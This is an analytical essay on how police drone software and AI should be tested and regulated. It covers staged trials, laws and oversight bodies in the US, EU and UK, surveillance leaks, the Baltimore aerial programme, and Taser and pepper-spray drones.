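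Supporters of testing can reply that full deployment would film the same people and more, while the city would learn less from it. This is a good answer to people who want to deploy now, but not to people who want no drones at all. The burden is also uneven, because a trial of drone responses to gunshot alerts will probably take place in a district with many alerts. Its residents have the most to gain from a faster response, but they will also have most of the needless flights over their homes. At the least, the city should tell them before the trial starts, publish errors during it, and compensate anyone the system harms.

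Results from one city may not apply in another. In France, SNCF and RATP used the same company's software during the same Olympics, but 62% of SNCF's abandoned-object alerts were false, compared with 78% of RATP's. The committee found that camera height, lighting and station furniture affected the results. A new city therefore needs to repeat only the stages that depend on the place. A motor that fails in Denver will probably fail in Dallas too, so cities can share crash data and range tests. Each city still needs its own shadow mode, because addresses, fireworks and buildings differ between cities.

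Software updates raise a similar problem, since a city may be using a different version a year after the test. France's software didn't learn from the video it analysed, which kept the tested system fairly stable but also slowed improvement. Suppliers retrained their software after early errors, but there was time to install only some of the changes before the Games.

A workable compromise is to freeze the software during each stage. When an update arrives, staff can run it on the stored recordings, repeat the range tests it might affect and put it in shadow mode for a few weeks. The count of clean flights should restart for whatever the update has changed. A new flight controller would make most of the earlier evidence about crashes obsolete, but a new map of addresses would not. Suppliers who want to update their software every week will find this slow, but without these checks, earlier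 results are weak evidence of how the updated software will perform.

The most serious objection to staged testing is that delay leads to deaths. RAND's self-driving car model and Charlton's argument that officers need better information now both lend this some support. The harm from delay depends on what the city does while it tests. In the gunshot example, pilots keep sending drones to alerts during testing, so the city loses only the time an automatic launch would save. If that is 30 seconds and testing takes 15 months, a city like Denver would lose up to 30 seconds on each of about 4,800 alerts. That might matter for a few people with gunshot wounds, but the harm would be far smaller than that of having no drones.

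A city that has no pilots at night has more to lose from each month of testing, because its alternative to an automatic launch is no drone at all. Such a city has good reason to run the early stages at the same time and to start its supervised trial with the night shift. It could also plan one check halfway through the trial and extend automatic launches early if the benefit were already clear. It shouldn't check every week and stop at the first good result, because even a system with no benefit will sometimes have a good week by chance.

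## Who should decide that a system is ready?

The FAA grants waivers that let American police fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. These waivers address the risk of collisions, as EFF explains, so they are no evidence that a force's gun detector can tell a gun from a phone, or that a noise complaint justifies filming somebody's back garden. The proposed Part 108 rule is also about flight, so it wouldn't settle these questions. Whether anybody outside the police checks a force's detectors and its reasons for filming depends on where the force is.

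### Who can refuse

| Who | When they can refuse | Main drawback as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Police department | Before buying a system, or at any time afterwards | It wants the benefits and may have only the seller's figures |
| City council | When it votes on a purchase, a budget or a renewal | Its members rarely have technical staff to check claims |
| Court | Usually after somebody sues | It rules on whether a use is lawful, which may not settle whether the software is accurate |
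| National regulator | Before or during use, if it has the legal power | It may know little about local conditions |
| Supplier | Before selling or updating a system | It loses money by refusing |

Suppliers know the most about their own software, but customers can pressure them. For example, the maker of the police drone that hit a Cessna near Toronto had removed a safety prompt at the police force's request.

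### California's AB 481

In California, elected politicians have to vote on police drones. AB 481, a state law in force since 2022, classes them as "military equipment". The label covers everything on a statutory list, whether or not soldiers use it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024).

A police department must write a policy for its drones and post it online at least 30 days before a public hearing. The council must then adopt the policy by ordinance before the department buys or borrows a drone or applies for a grant to pay for one.

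California's *Government Code Section 7070* allows a council to approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative can achieve the same safety objective, that the policy will protect the public's safety and civil liberties, that any purchase is reasonably cost-effective compared with the alternatives, and that the department has followed its earlier policies or corrected any breaches. Every year the department must report on how it used the equipment, what it cost, and any complaints or violations. The council must also vote each year on whether to renew its approval.

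The council must also approve any use of existing equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". If a council approved drones that officers launch and fly, adding automatic launch or face recognition should therefore require another vote. But the law defines a type of equipment by the manufacturer's model number, so an annual report could list the same drone as last year even if an update had added new functions.

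The law's bigger weakness is that it doesn't require departments to report false alerts or misses. A council could find that drones are necessary for safety after hearing a few impressive stories. But cities may add their own requirements, so a council could ask for error rates before it votes. State police bodies face much less scrutiny because they only have to publish a policy and send the governor a copy.

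### Berkeley's proposed programme

When Berkeley's police proposed a DFR programme, the city's Police Accountability Board asked a law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, for an independent review. In February 2026 Maftah presented the review, which recommended that the council reject the proposal in its current form.

The review found some strengths in the draft policy. The policy limited drones to 13 kinds of emergency, required the police to publish each flight within 14 days, and gave them 60 days to delete footage that wasn't evidence. It also required the watch commander, the police chief and the city manager to approve each use, which Maftah counts as a strength. But a drone would rarely arrive first if three people had to approve each flight, so in practice officials would probably have to approve whole categories of flight in advance.

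The gaps were larger. The policy had no measure of success, no ban on recording sound, no controls on the supplier's access to data, and no limit on flights over any one neighbourhood. The police disclosed continuing costs of about $277,000 a year but left out mobile data, video storage and replacement drones. In December 2025 federal regulators had put three of the four proposed models on a restricted list, so the city might have to replace them early. AB 481 requires a council to find a purchase cost-effective, which it can hardly do without knowing these costs.

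Maftah doubts that written limits are enough, because San Francisco's police flew 78% of their drone missions for property crimes and also sent drones to public events such as Pride. If Berkeley's council goes ahead anyway, she recommends an independent risk assessment, followed by a 12-month pilot limited to violent crime, fires, and search and rescue. The council would set binding targets by ordinance before the pilot began, and the programme would end unless the council renewed it.

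Part of her case for rejection is weak, since San Francisco's clearance rates don't show whether drones help. The missing costs and targets would still justify sending the proposal back. Her suggested targets cover response time, compliance with warrants, fairness between neighbourhoods, and cost, but Berkeley could meet all of them without anyone counting how often a pilot or a program mistook a phone for a gun.

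### The federal memorandum

Federal agencies have stricter rules on testing. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the head of the White House budget office, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes this of AI that moves an aircraft that could seriously injure someone, detects weapons, identifies suspects, or tracks vehicles over time in public places. That list covers most of what an automated police drone might do, and the label applies even if a human checks the output.

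Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Somebody in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a human. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system.

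The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so city and county police don't have to meet its requirements. A council could copy the requirements, but it should be careful about copying the exceptions. Small pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out "when possible", but someone walking under a drone seldom can. The same officer can waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

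The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with a new policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Vought's memorandum makes chief AI officers responsible for championing their agencies' AI goals, so the official who can lift these bans also has the job of promoting AI.

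Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with AI risk management requirements. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a few of the 28 agencies it contacted appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The deadline had some effect, since the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to an earlier stage.

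### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act binds both police forces and their suppliers. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, University of Leeds, 2026) cites the Act as a precedent for requiring evidence before deployment, because it classes police uses as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment for them. The duties for these uses were postponed and now start in December 2027.

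The Act's list of high-risk uses is narrower than that summary suggests. It includes identifying people at a distance by their faces. It also includes software that assesses emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, so it would probably cover a program that chose which calls got a drone. The list doesn't name weapon detection, although a false report of a gun may be the most dangerous mistake a drone could make.

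For most of the listed uses, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. The supplier must also state how accurate the system is, and a public body such as a police force must assess the effect on people's rights before first using it. Face identification is more tightly controlled, and police may use it live in public places only for a few serious purposes, normally with permission from a court or an independent authority. This is one of the few cases in which a judge can refuse to allow a use beforehand.

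The Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a supervisor can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, ignore an output and stop the system. For remote face identification, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a country can exempt its police if it considers the requirement disproportionate. These rules give supervisors the means to catch errors but don't require them to catch a minimum share in a test.

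Suppliers can test unfinished systems in a regulatory sandbox, a programme supervised by a public authority. They can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, under an approved plan and normally for up to six months. People in such tests usually have to consent. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not have any negative effect on those people. Shadow mode could meet that condition because nobody acts on the output, but a trial in which officers stopped people because of an alert probably couldn't.

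### British courts and the planned law

The leading British case shows the power and limits of a court. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over live face recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used it unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was also flawed, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the force from checking.

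The court did not ban the technology, and it considered the intrusion on Bridges himself proportionate. It ruled about three years after the force had started using face recognition in public. By the same reasoning, a British force would be taking a risk if it put recognition software on a drone with only the supplier's word that the software was unbiased.

Each British police force still largely decides for itself how to buy, test and use AI, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). The magazine describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to video of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited.

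The government's answer includes a national centre called Police.AI, part of a £115 million investment over three years. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*, the centre will build and test AI tools, keep a registry of what forces use, and help spread successful projects. Pooling expertise is sensible, but an organisation that builds tools and promotes their use is badly placed to reject them.

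The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, also proposes a separate, independent body to monitor and enforce compliance with a proposed law on face recognition and "similar technologies". Police would need independent tests for bias, and could use face recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present.

Biometric Update reports that the new watchdog could pause deployments. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a weaker power, under which enforcement action could, in extreme cases, lead to a court injunction against a force that had broken the rules. The watchdog would have to persuade a judge, and the police would probably already be using the system by then.

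William Webster, the commissioner who now oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, supports the plan and expects face recognition to spread to drones. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether each application works and is acceptable. As of 17 November, the government had neither said who would nor put its bill before Parliament. A gun detector doesn't identify anyone, so the law may not cover it unless Parliament adds it.

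### The case for pausing general-purpose models

Relins and Birks think existing safeguards don't work for general-purpose AI models. In their preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, they compare these models with narrow AI, which developers train for one defined task, such as deciding whether two pictures show the same face. They argue that four things are much harder to assess in general-purpose models.

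The first is accuracy. The developers of a face matcher decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, so they can count its errors. A general-purpose model might write three paragraphs about what a drone filmed. Every sentence could be true, and the account could still mislead officers by omitting that a man had put down his knife. Relins and Birks cite a study of AI-written code in which programs that passed automatic checks were often still unfit for use.

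Bias is harder to find when a model describes people in words, because it can lie in the wording. A tester can compare a face matcher's error rates for different groups, but it is harder to notice that a model tends to call one group "aggressive" and another "distressed". In some research, models that passed direct tests for prejudice still associated race with weapons. Such an association could matter a great deal when a model labels a blurred object in someone's hand.

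Explanations are also less reliable for general-purpose models than for narrow systems. Developers can change a narrow system's inputs and see which ones affect the result. A general-purpose model readily generates reasons for its answer, but experiments have found that those reasons often aren't what produced it.

Fluent assessments weaken accountability because they read like a colleague's work. A match score leaves it clear what the software contributed and what the officer decided, whereas a well-argued report may simply persuade the officer. In experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

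Relins and Birks then argue that human review can't make up for these systems' flaws without using up the time they were meant to save. Narrow software does one technical job while the officer adds context and makes the decision, but a general-purpose model does the officer's own analysis. A reviewer can't tell what the model's summary of an hour of video got wrong without watching the whole hour.

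They also doubt that outside experts can certify the models, because experts have no agreed criteria or methods for doing so. They do not think restricting high-stakes uses is enough either, because a supervisor may rely on a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger.

They therefore want police to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed methods for evaluating the models on specific police tasks and have enough findings to describe how the models behave on those tasks. A body independent of suppliers, police and the parts of government that have promised savings would decide when the evidence was sufficient. It would need technical expertise and the legal power to refuse or suspend a system. It would publish its methods and findings, and could require a new evaluation whenever a model changed.

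Some argue that the evidence has to come before a police force adopts a tool, because the force will find it hard to give the tool up once it has paid for it and trained staff to depend on it. France's repeated extensions of its camera trial suggest that they are right about the difficulty.

Relins and Birks's argument about human review goes too far for some drone work, because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. If a model searches seven hours of video for a red van and returns 20 clips, an officer can check them in a few minutes. But the officer would see only what the model had flagged, so Relins and Birks are right that looking for what it missed means doing the original work again.

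Testers can also measure accuracy if the question has a definite answer. Zhou and colleagues did this for their patrol-robot tool, which runs on a general-purpose model, by counting how many staged incidents it flagged. A police force could do the same for the question "Is this person holding a gun?" if it fixed the wording, the model version and the filming conditions. The result would no longer apply once an officer typed a different question, which takes seconds with these models.

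The condition for ending the pause is vague. Relins and Birks call it "concrete and achievable", but they don't give an error rate, a number of studies or a deadline, so a cautious body could keep asking for more evidence. They also argue that findings from one setting transfer poorly to another, and that each deployment must therefore produce its own evidence under operational conditions. A pause that stopped all work on live police data would make that evidence impossible to collect. Allowing shadow mode during the pause would solve most of this problem.

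### The case for local discretion and speed

Vought's memorandum makes the official American case for moving quickly. It tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and requires their impact assessments to consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it. This requirement is a good corrective for a regulator whose main power is to refuse. Regulators may be too cautious because people will blame them for approving a drone that hurts someone, but will rarely hear about a person who died because a regulator delayed a useful one.

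There is also a case for leaving the decision to local people, because they get the benefits and live under the flights, and because the same software can perform differently in different places. In The Independent's *Live facial recognition nationwide rollout amid major policing reforms*, Hertfordshire's elected police commissioner warns that huge regional forces would be "less interested in local priorities, harder to hold to account". He was objecting to police mergers rather than AI rules, but a national regulator could have the same faults.

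Local control can also produce restraint. Merseyside Police have held back from using face recognition because of concerns about some 300,000 custody photographs. Local politicians can also ask whether a tool is worth the money, which a safety regulator might not. Mike Neville, a former London detective, told the New Statesman that his old force identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, and that software accounted for only 2,126. He wonders why the money isn't going to staff. A council could find out which method costs less per suspect, since his figures don't show this.

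Most councils can't test software themselves. A university law centre helped Berkeley with its review, but even that review proposed no measure of recognition errors. Few of the American agencies with FAA waivers could run a proper trial of a gun detector.

Central testing needn't be slower, either. The British government complains that police are "radically under-utilising technology and data" because 43 forces in England and Wales each make their own decisions. One good set of tests could save most forces from repeating the work.

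A national body could test drone software and refuse any that failed, while each council decided whether the remaining products were worth using locally and for which calls. Councils shouldn't be able to override a refusal, or be required to buy a product that passed. The national body would need deadlines, and would have to explain each refusal so that suppliers and police could challenge it.

### Drones that run narrow software

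Much of the software on police drones seems to be narrow. Following a route, avoiding a wall, reading a number plate and matching a face are all defined tasks with measurable errors. The pause wouldn't cover software built only for these tasks, and Relins and Birks say that police should prefer narrow tools wherever such tools can do the job.

They don't claim that narrow tools are safe. The biased face-search software that British police forces asked to have back was narrow, and its errors were measurable. Measuring errors protects people only if someone can and will act on the results, so there is a good case for giving a regulator power over narrow software too, even without a pause.

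The pause would cover chatbots that search for people by description, and programs that use a general-purpose model to describe a scene or recommend a response. Relins and Birks want the rule to follow "the model, not the wrapper", so a product sold as a simple gun detector would count if a general-purpose model did the detecting. A single step that used such a model would bring the whole system under the pause. For example, if a general-purpose model summarised emergency calls and an ordinary program launched a drone whenever a summary mentioned a shooting, the pause would cover the automatic launch, even if the drone's flight software used no general-purpose model.

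A council can't apply this rule unless it knows what software performs each step. A supplier could replace a narrow detector with a general-purpose model in an overnight update, without changing the aircraft or its model number. Contracts should require the supplier to disclose such a change in advance and let the police refuse it.

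## Are there roles that no test could justify?

A regulator could reject a gun detector that mistakes too many phones for guns. Some opponents of police drones would refuse certain roles even to a system that never made a mistake. They object mainly to drones filming people whom nobody suspects of a crime and to drones using force.

### Filming people who aren't suspects

In June 2026 two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found that anyone with the right web address could watch live video from five San Francisco police drones. WIRED reported in July that somebody with access to the department's Skydio account had apparently created the link six months earlier without requiring a login. The researchers recorded about 48 hours of the feed, which included 20 flights and more than three hours of colour video. The police said that the researchers had obtained the link improperly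 and that the department had since tightened its sharing rules.

Police rarely release drone video, so the leak is probably the best public evidence of what the cameras record. WIRED ran object-detection software on the colour videos and found hundreds of people and vehicles. Dozens of faces were clear, and one frame of a downtown junction contained 34 people. On some flights, drones followed suspects whom officers then detained. On another, a drone responding to a report of a prowler zoomed in on a young person sitting on a roof wearing headphones, then flew away.

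Jay Stanley, who studies surveillance for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the footage in an article for the organization. In one video a drone follows two men in a car and zooms in through the open sunroof until the passenger's phone screen is visible. Stanley admits that he began to find the men suspicious himself, because they seemed to be driving aimlessly. Then they parked, took a basketball out of the boot and went to play.

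Stanley was most struck that nobody in the videos looked up. People can hear a police helicopter, but they don't notice a small drone a couple of hundred feet above them. He expects that people will eventually assume the police may be watching whenever they are outdoors, and will behave less freely. The videos can't show whether he is right, because the people in them didn't know about the drones.

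None of these complaints depends on a mistake by the drone. It followed the right car and stayed with it. EFF makes a similar objection, that drones film back gardens, roofs and windows from distances at which people don't know they are there. Lipton, its investigator, says that an officer can't just "take a peek in my backyard whenever they want", in an interview with Karp (2026), in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*

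An average police drone flight in Chula Vista passed over 13 census blocks and potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the camera, according to a WIRED analysis quoted in Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times*. If that held for all of the nearly 20,000 flights in six years, the average resident of this city of 277,000 was under a flight path about 340 times, or roughly once a week. The camera won't have filmed everyone below, so true exposure was lower. Exposure was also uneven, with drones spending ten times as long over a typical block on the working-class, largely immigrant west side as over a typical block on the east side. Some of that gap may reflect where emergency calls come from, but most people under a flight path hadn't made one.

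Better recognition would make this problem worse. At present nobody has time to watch most of the video, which protects the people in it. Stanley told WIRED that AI can examine every frame. If face recognition were accurate enough to work from the air, it would turn three hours of street video into a list of who was where and with whom, whereas a program that got half the names wrong would produce a poor list.

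Accurate recognition can also reduce filming, but only if a police force chooses to use it that way. Software that reliably distinguished windows from walls could blur the windows before a pilot saw them, and software that found a missing child quickly could let the drone return sooner.

### The Baltimore planes

Baltimore's police tried a much broader kind of aerial surveillance in 2020, using crewed planes rather than drones. A lawsuit over the programme led to *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit that is still the most relevant American ruling.

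A contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, photographed about 32 square miles of Baltimore every second. Its planes covered roughly 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, weather permitting. Under the contract, each person or car took up only one pixel, so nobody could recognise a face or read a number plate from the images. After a shooting or an armed robbery, analysts followed the dots at the scene backwards and forwards in time. They could report where the people had come from, where they went next and whom they met. They could also check street cameras and plate readers along the way.

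Community activists sued, and in June 2021 the court ruled for them by eight votes to seven. It held that looking at the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and that the police had violated the amendment by not getting a warrant.

The majority relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about records of where a suspect's phone had been. Police have always been able to follow somebody for a short time, but a long record of someone's movements shows their habits, such as which church or clinic they visit. Baltimore's record also covered everyone, so the police could choose a suspect today and look up what that person did last month.

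The city argued that the dots were anonymous and that the planes didn't fly at night. The judges replied that most people start and end the day at home, so analysts could often find the same person again the next morning. They also cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random points from each user's location history were enough to single out 95% of them.

Judge Wilkinson, who wrote the main dissent, pointed out that 335 people had been murdered in Baltimore in 2020. The programme was a six-month experiment with limits on its use, and the city had already cancelled it. He thought the court should have dismissed the appeal, and that its ruling would discourage other cities from trying anything new. His point about murders is serious, but it doesn't show that the planes reduced them. The court described the pilot's results as mixed.

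The ruling doesn't prohibit police from flying a drone to an emergency. The judges distinguished Baltimore's citywide record from operations that watch one target, and they didn't object to any single image. A force that stored the video from thousands of short flights and searched it later would be harder to defend under the ruling. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office reports in *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026) that in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location data, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Constitution applies only when police examine data from a long period. The office accepts that the decision doesn't make every brief drone flight a search.

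The labor required also limited what Baltimore could do. Between 15 and 25 analysts worked on the images, and over about six months they helped with some 200 cases, which is roughly two or three weeks of one person's work per case. Software that could follow the dots automatically would remove this limit, and police could then trace people in minor cases, such as a stolen bicycle, as easily as in murder cases.

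### Do limits on filming hold?

Supporters reply that rules can prevent most of this harm without grounding the drones. The Public Defender's Office itself lists five Californian cities, including Chula Vista and Culver City, whose police say they don't use drones for routine patrols or random surveillance. Karp reports that Minnesota law requires police to delete drone video within seven days unless it is part of an active investigation. If a drone flies only to emergencies and its footage is deleted after a week, police can't use it to reconstruct anyone's movements last month.

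This is a good reply if police follow the rules, but in Baltimore they didn't. The police commissioner had told the city's spending board that the contractor would delete unanalysed images after 45 days. An audit by the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, found that the contractor kept everything for the first three months, partly because of technical problems. After that, whenever police asked about an incident and the planes had captured something relevant, the contractor indefinitely kept all images from the day of the incident. Police made so many requests that it kept the images from most days.

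Under San Francisco police rules, pilots should take reasonable precautions, such as turning the camera away, to avoid filming private places. The leaked videos covered whole flights, and Stanley could see furniture and a Persian carpet through apartment windows. Some departments tell pilots to keep the camera facing forward on the way to a call. Stanley thinks the leak destroys the case for this as a privacy measure, because a forward-facing camera points straight into tall buildings. Pointing the camera at the horizon may still help over bungalows, but in a dense city it would be safer not to record until the drone arrives.

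The city's limits on when drones may fly have also loosened. In 2024 the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's council, approved drones for vehicle pursuits, active criminal investigations and a list of other uses that didn't include patrols. The police reported about 1,122 deployments in 2025, some for patrols, and the board approved that report in 2026. The Public Defender's Office argues that state law required a new ordinance before the patrols began. A draft policy would allow drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed".

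The office defends people whom the police arrest, so it isn't neutral, but its argument about patrols is strong. When a drone answers a call, the police already have a reason to look, and that reason limits where the drone goes and when it leaves. On patrol, the police use the drone to watch everyone in view and find a reason afterwards.

The police are also under pressure to fly drones more often. The draft policy, the San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), quotes a city law that requires the department to use drones "to the maximum extent possible", subject to the city's privacy policies. In KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026), an officer said that crime had fallen by a further 20% this year and gave the drones much of the credit. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall the drones caused.

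Protests are a particular worry because people may stay away if they think the police are recording who attends. San Francisco's police flew drones over the Pride celebrations for more than five hours in June 2024. In Gazetteer SF's *SFPD quietly deployed drones at Outside Lands*, Brian Cox of the Public Defender's Office says that being able to record everyone's face at a protest would have a clear chilling effect. The department says it isn't interested in monitoring people who take part in such events. The Public Defender's Office replies, reasonably, that the department should write that into the policy, because a later police chief may have different interests.

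Courts haven't reliably filled the gap. Residents of Sonoma County, California, have sued over a drone programme that began as a search for unlicensed cannabis farms. They say it went on to record fenced yards and hot tubs, and one woman learned that a drone had photographed her outdoor bath. The case concerns code inspectors rather than police, and the county says it takes the complaint seriously. In a similar case, the Michigan Supreme Court let a township use drone photographs of a couple's property as evidence because the rule excluding illegally obtained evidence didn't apply to civil cases. The judges declined to decide whether the flight was an unreasonable search.

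The failures in Baltimore and San Francisco suggest that limits are fragile when they depend on a pilot's discretion in mid-flight or have an exception that the police can trigger themselves. They can't show how often limits fail in general, because a city whose pilots follow the rules doesn't make the news. Outside control did eventually work in Baltimore. A new mayor who opposed the planes took office, the city ended the contract, and the police and the contractor deleted about 86% of the images.

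A police force could make its limits harder to break by using software that records only at the scene and deletes footage on a fixed date. An outside auditor would still need to check that nobody had changed the settings. These measures would answer much of the objection to storing video, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the police shouldn't be able to watch people silently from the air at all.

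### A Taser on a drone

Many police departments forbid weapons on their drones. Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, has tried to change this. It asked its AI ethics board, a group of outside advisers, about a small pilot in which police would use a Taser drone only when it might spare an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan, to place Taser drones in schools and other public places and activate them in response to AI-powered camera surveillance. The board had never considered this use. Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they complained that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. They also thought the drones had "no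 realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022).

Axon did not give up after the halt. At an Axon conference the following winter, its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced partnerships with several drone companies, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. Axon later bought a military drone maker, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

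In Axon's plan, software could call for a drone, but a human operator would decide whether to use the Taser. The company said the operator would have to accept "legal and moral responsibility" for any force, according to Police Magazine. The plan therefore raised the question of whether police should use force from a distance, which is separate from whether software should choose the target.

The best argument for remote force is that nobody has to shoot in self-defence. An officer at a door may have a fraction of a second to decide whether a man is holding a phone or a gun, and many officers in the Canadian simulation made lethal errors under stress. A drone pilot can wait to see what the object is, because the pilot risks only the drone by waiting. The pilot may also be able to use a stun gun or pepper spray where an officer would need a firearm. Bystanders could still be in danger while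 the pilot waits.

The board took this argument seriously. Its former members write in a summary published by the Policing Project that a Taser drone might save lives by replacing guns. But they feared that police would abuse it, as some officers have abused ordinary Tasers by using them on children, elderly people and people already in restraints, and that police would use force more often. The board commissioned a review of research on ordinary Tasers, which found mixed evidence about whether they increase the use of force.

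An invented example shows why the second fear matters. Suppose a police force shoots 10 people a year. After adopting Taser drones, it shoots 6, but it also stuns 50 people whom officers would otherwise have talked into surrendering. The pilot hits the intended person every time, so an accuracy test would show no errors. Whether the city is better off depends on how it weighs four fewer shootings against 50 more people stunned, and on whether those 50 were mostly dangerous or mostly uncooperative.

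Distance also makes it harder to judge whether somebody is giving up. A pilot sees only what the camera shows and may not hear a quiet answer over the rotors. A person who is deaf, confused or blinded by pepper spray may be unable to follow an order. A drone can't handcuff someone who surrenders, as an officer in the room could, so its pilot can only keep watching or use force again.

### Pepper-spray drones in schools

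Some schools now have a version of Axon's idea, with drones that carry pepper spray instead of a Taser. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, stores the drones in boxes inside school buildings and calls the system Campus Guardian Angel. By July 2026 at least nine schools had the drones or expected them within the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Five were in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, was the first to install them and planned to have 39.

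A teacher can summon the drones with a panic button. According to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), a camera that detects a weapon can also activate them. Pilots in Austin then fly the drones and try to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that they begin with a siren and an order to drop the gun and surrender, and use pepper spray if the person refuses. The drones can also ram someone at 60 miles an hour.

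The pilots work for the company, not the police, and could use force on a child. As in Axon's plan, software may raise the alarm, but a person chooses the target. If a camera flagged a bag of crisps as a gun, as the one in Baltimore County did, a pilot would have a few seconds to notice the error.

Marston argues that most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes, before police can arrive. Even after officers reached the school in Uvalde, they waited more than an hour to enter the classroom. A drone pilot, who is in no danger, has much less reason to wait. This is the strongest case for remote force, because the alternative may be that nobody confronts the attacker.

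School safety consultants doubt that the drones would work as planned. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the attacker. Another, Michael Dorn, pointed out that several teachers may press their buttons at once while the attacker moves through the building (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). The drones can break some windows, but they can't get through a closed door unless somebody opens it.

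Nobody had used the drones in a real shooting by July 2026. Florida plans to evaluate its pilot by counting violent incidents, measuring response times to threats, and asking students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. None of these measures would show whether a drone can stop a gunman, and a real test is unlikely to come soon. The Washington Post has counted 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. If the country has roughly 100,000 schools and all are equally at risk, nine schools would average one shooting about every 700 years. Large high schools probably face a higher risk, but the interval would still be very long.

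Useful evidence will therefore have to come from drills. Testers could hire actors to play an attacker, a fleeing student and an armed officer in plain clothes, without telling the pilots who is who, and count how often the pilots choose the wrong person. Florida approved another $564,000 for the next school year before the first drones had been used.

The role may also widen. Marston says the drones wouldn't break up a fistfight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. That may well be sensible, but knives are probably more common in schools than gunmen, so pilots could end up using force mostly in cases the sales pitch barely mentions.

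Cost is another objection. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, asks what schools will go without if they buy technology that works only after the shooting starts. Blad reports that leasing the system would cost a school about 50 cents per square foot a year, or $100,000 for a school of 200,000 square feet. Better drones would weaken this objection but wouldn't remove it, because the same money might still prevent more deaths if spent on something else.

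### When software chooses the target

The Axon board and Axon agreed more about automated force than about the pilot. The board decided that Axon should never release a drone with an autonomous weapon, and the company promised that a human operator would make every decision to use force.

There is a case for letting software choose the target. A drone's radio link to its pilot can fail, and software on board could act without it. Software might also save a few seconds in a school shooting, which could prevent another death. If tests showed that it picked the wrong person less often than a pilot did, the comparative standard would favour the software.

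A lower error rate wouldn't answer every objection. Testers can score software on whether it correctly identifies that a man is holding a gun, because that is a question of fact. But whether force is necessary depends on what he is about to do, whether he understood the warning and whether waiting would be safe, and experienced officers may disagree about the same video. Testers would have to choose one officer's judgment as the correct answer, so the accuracy score would only measure how often the software agreed with that officer.

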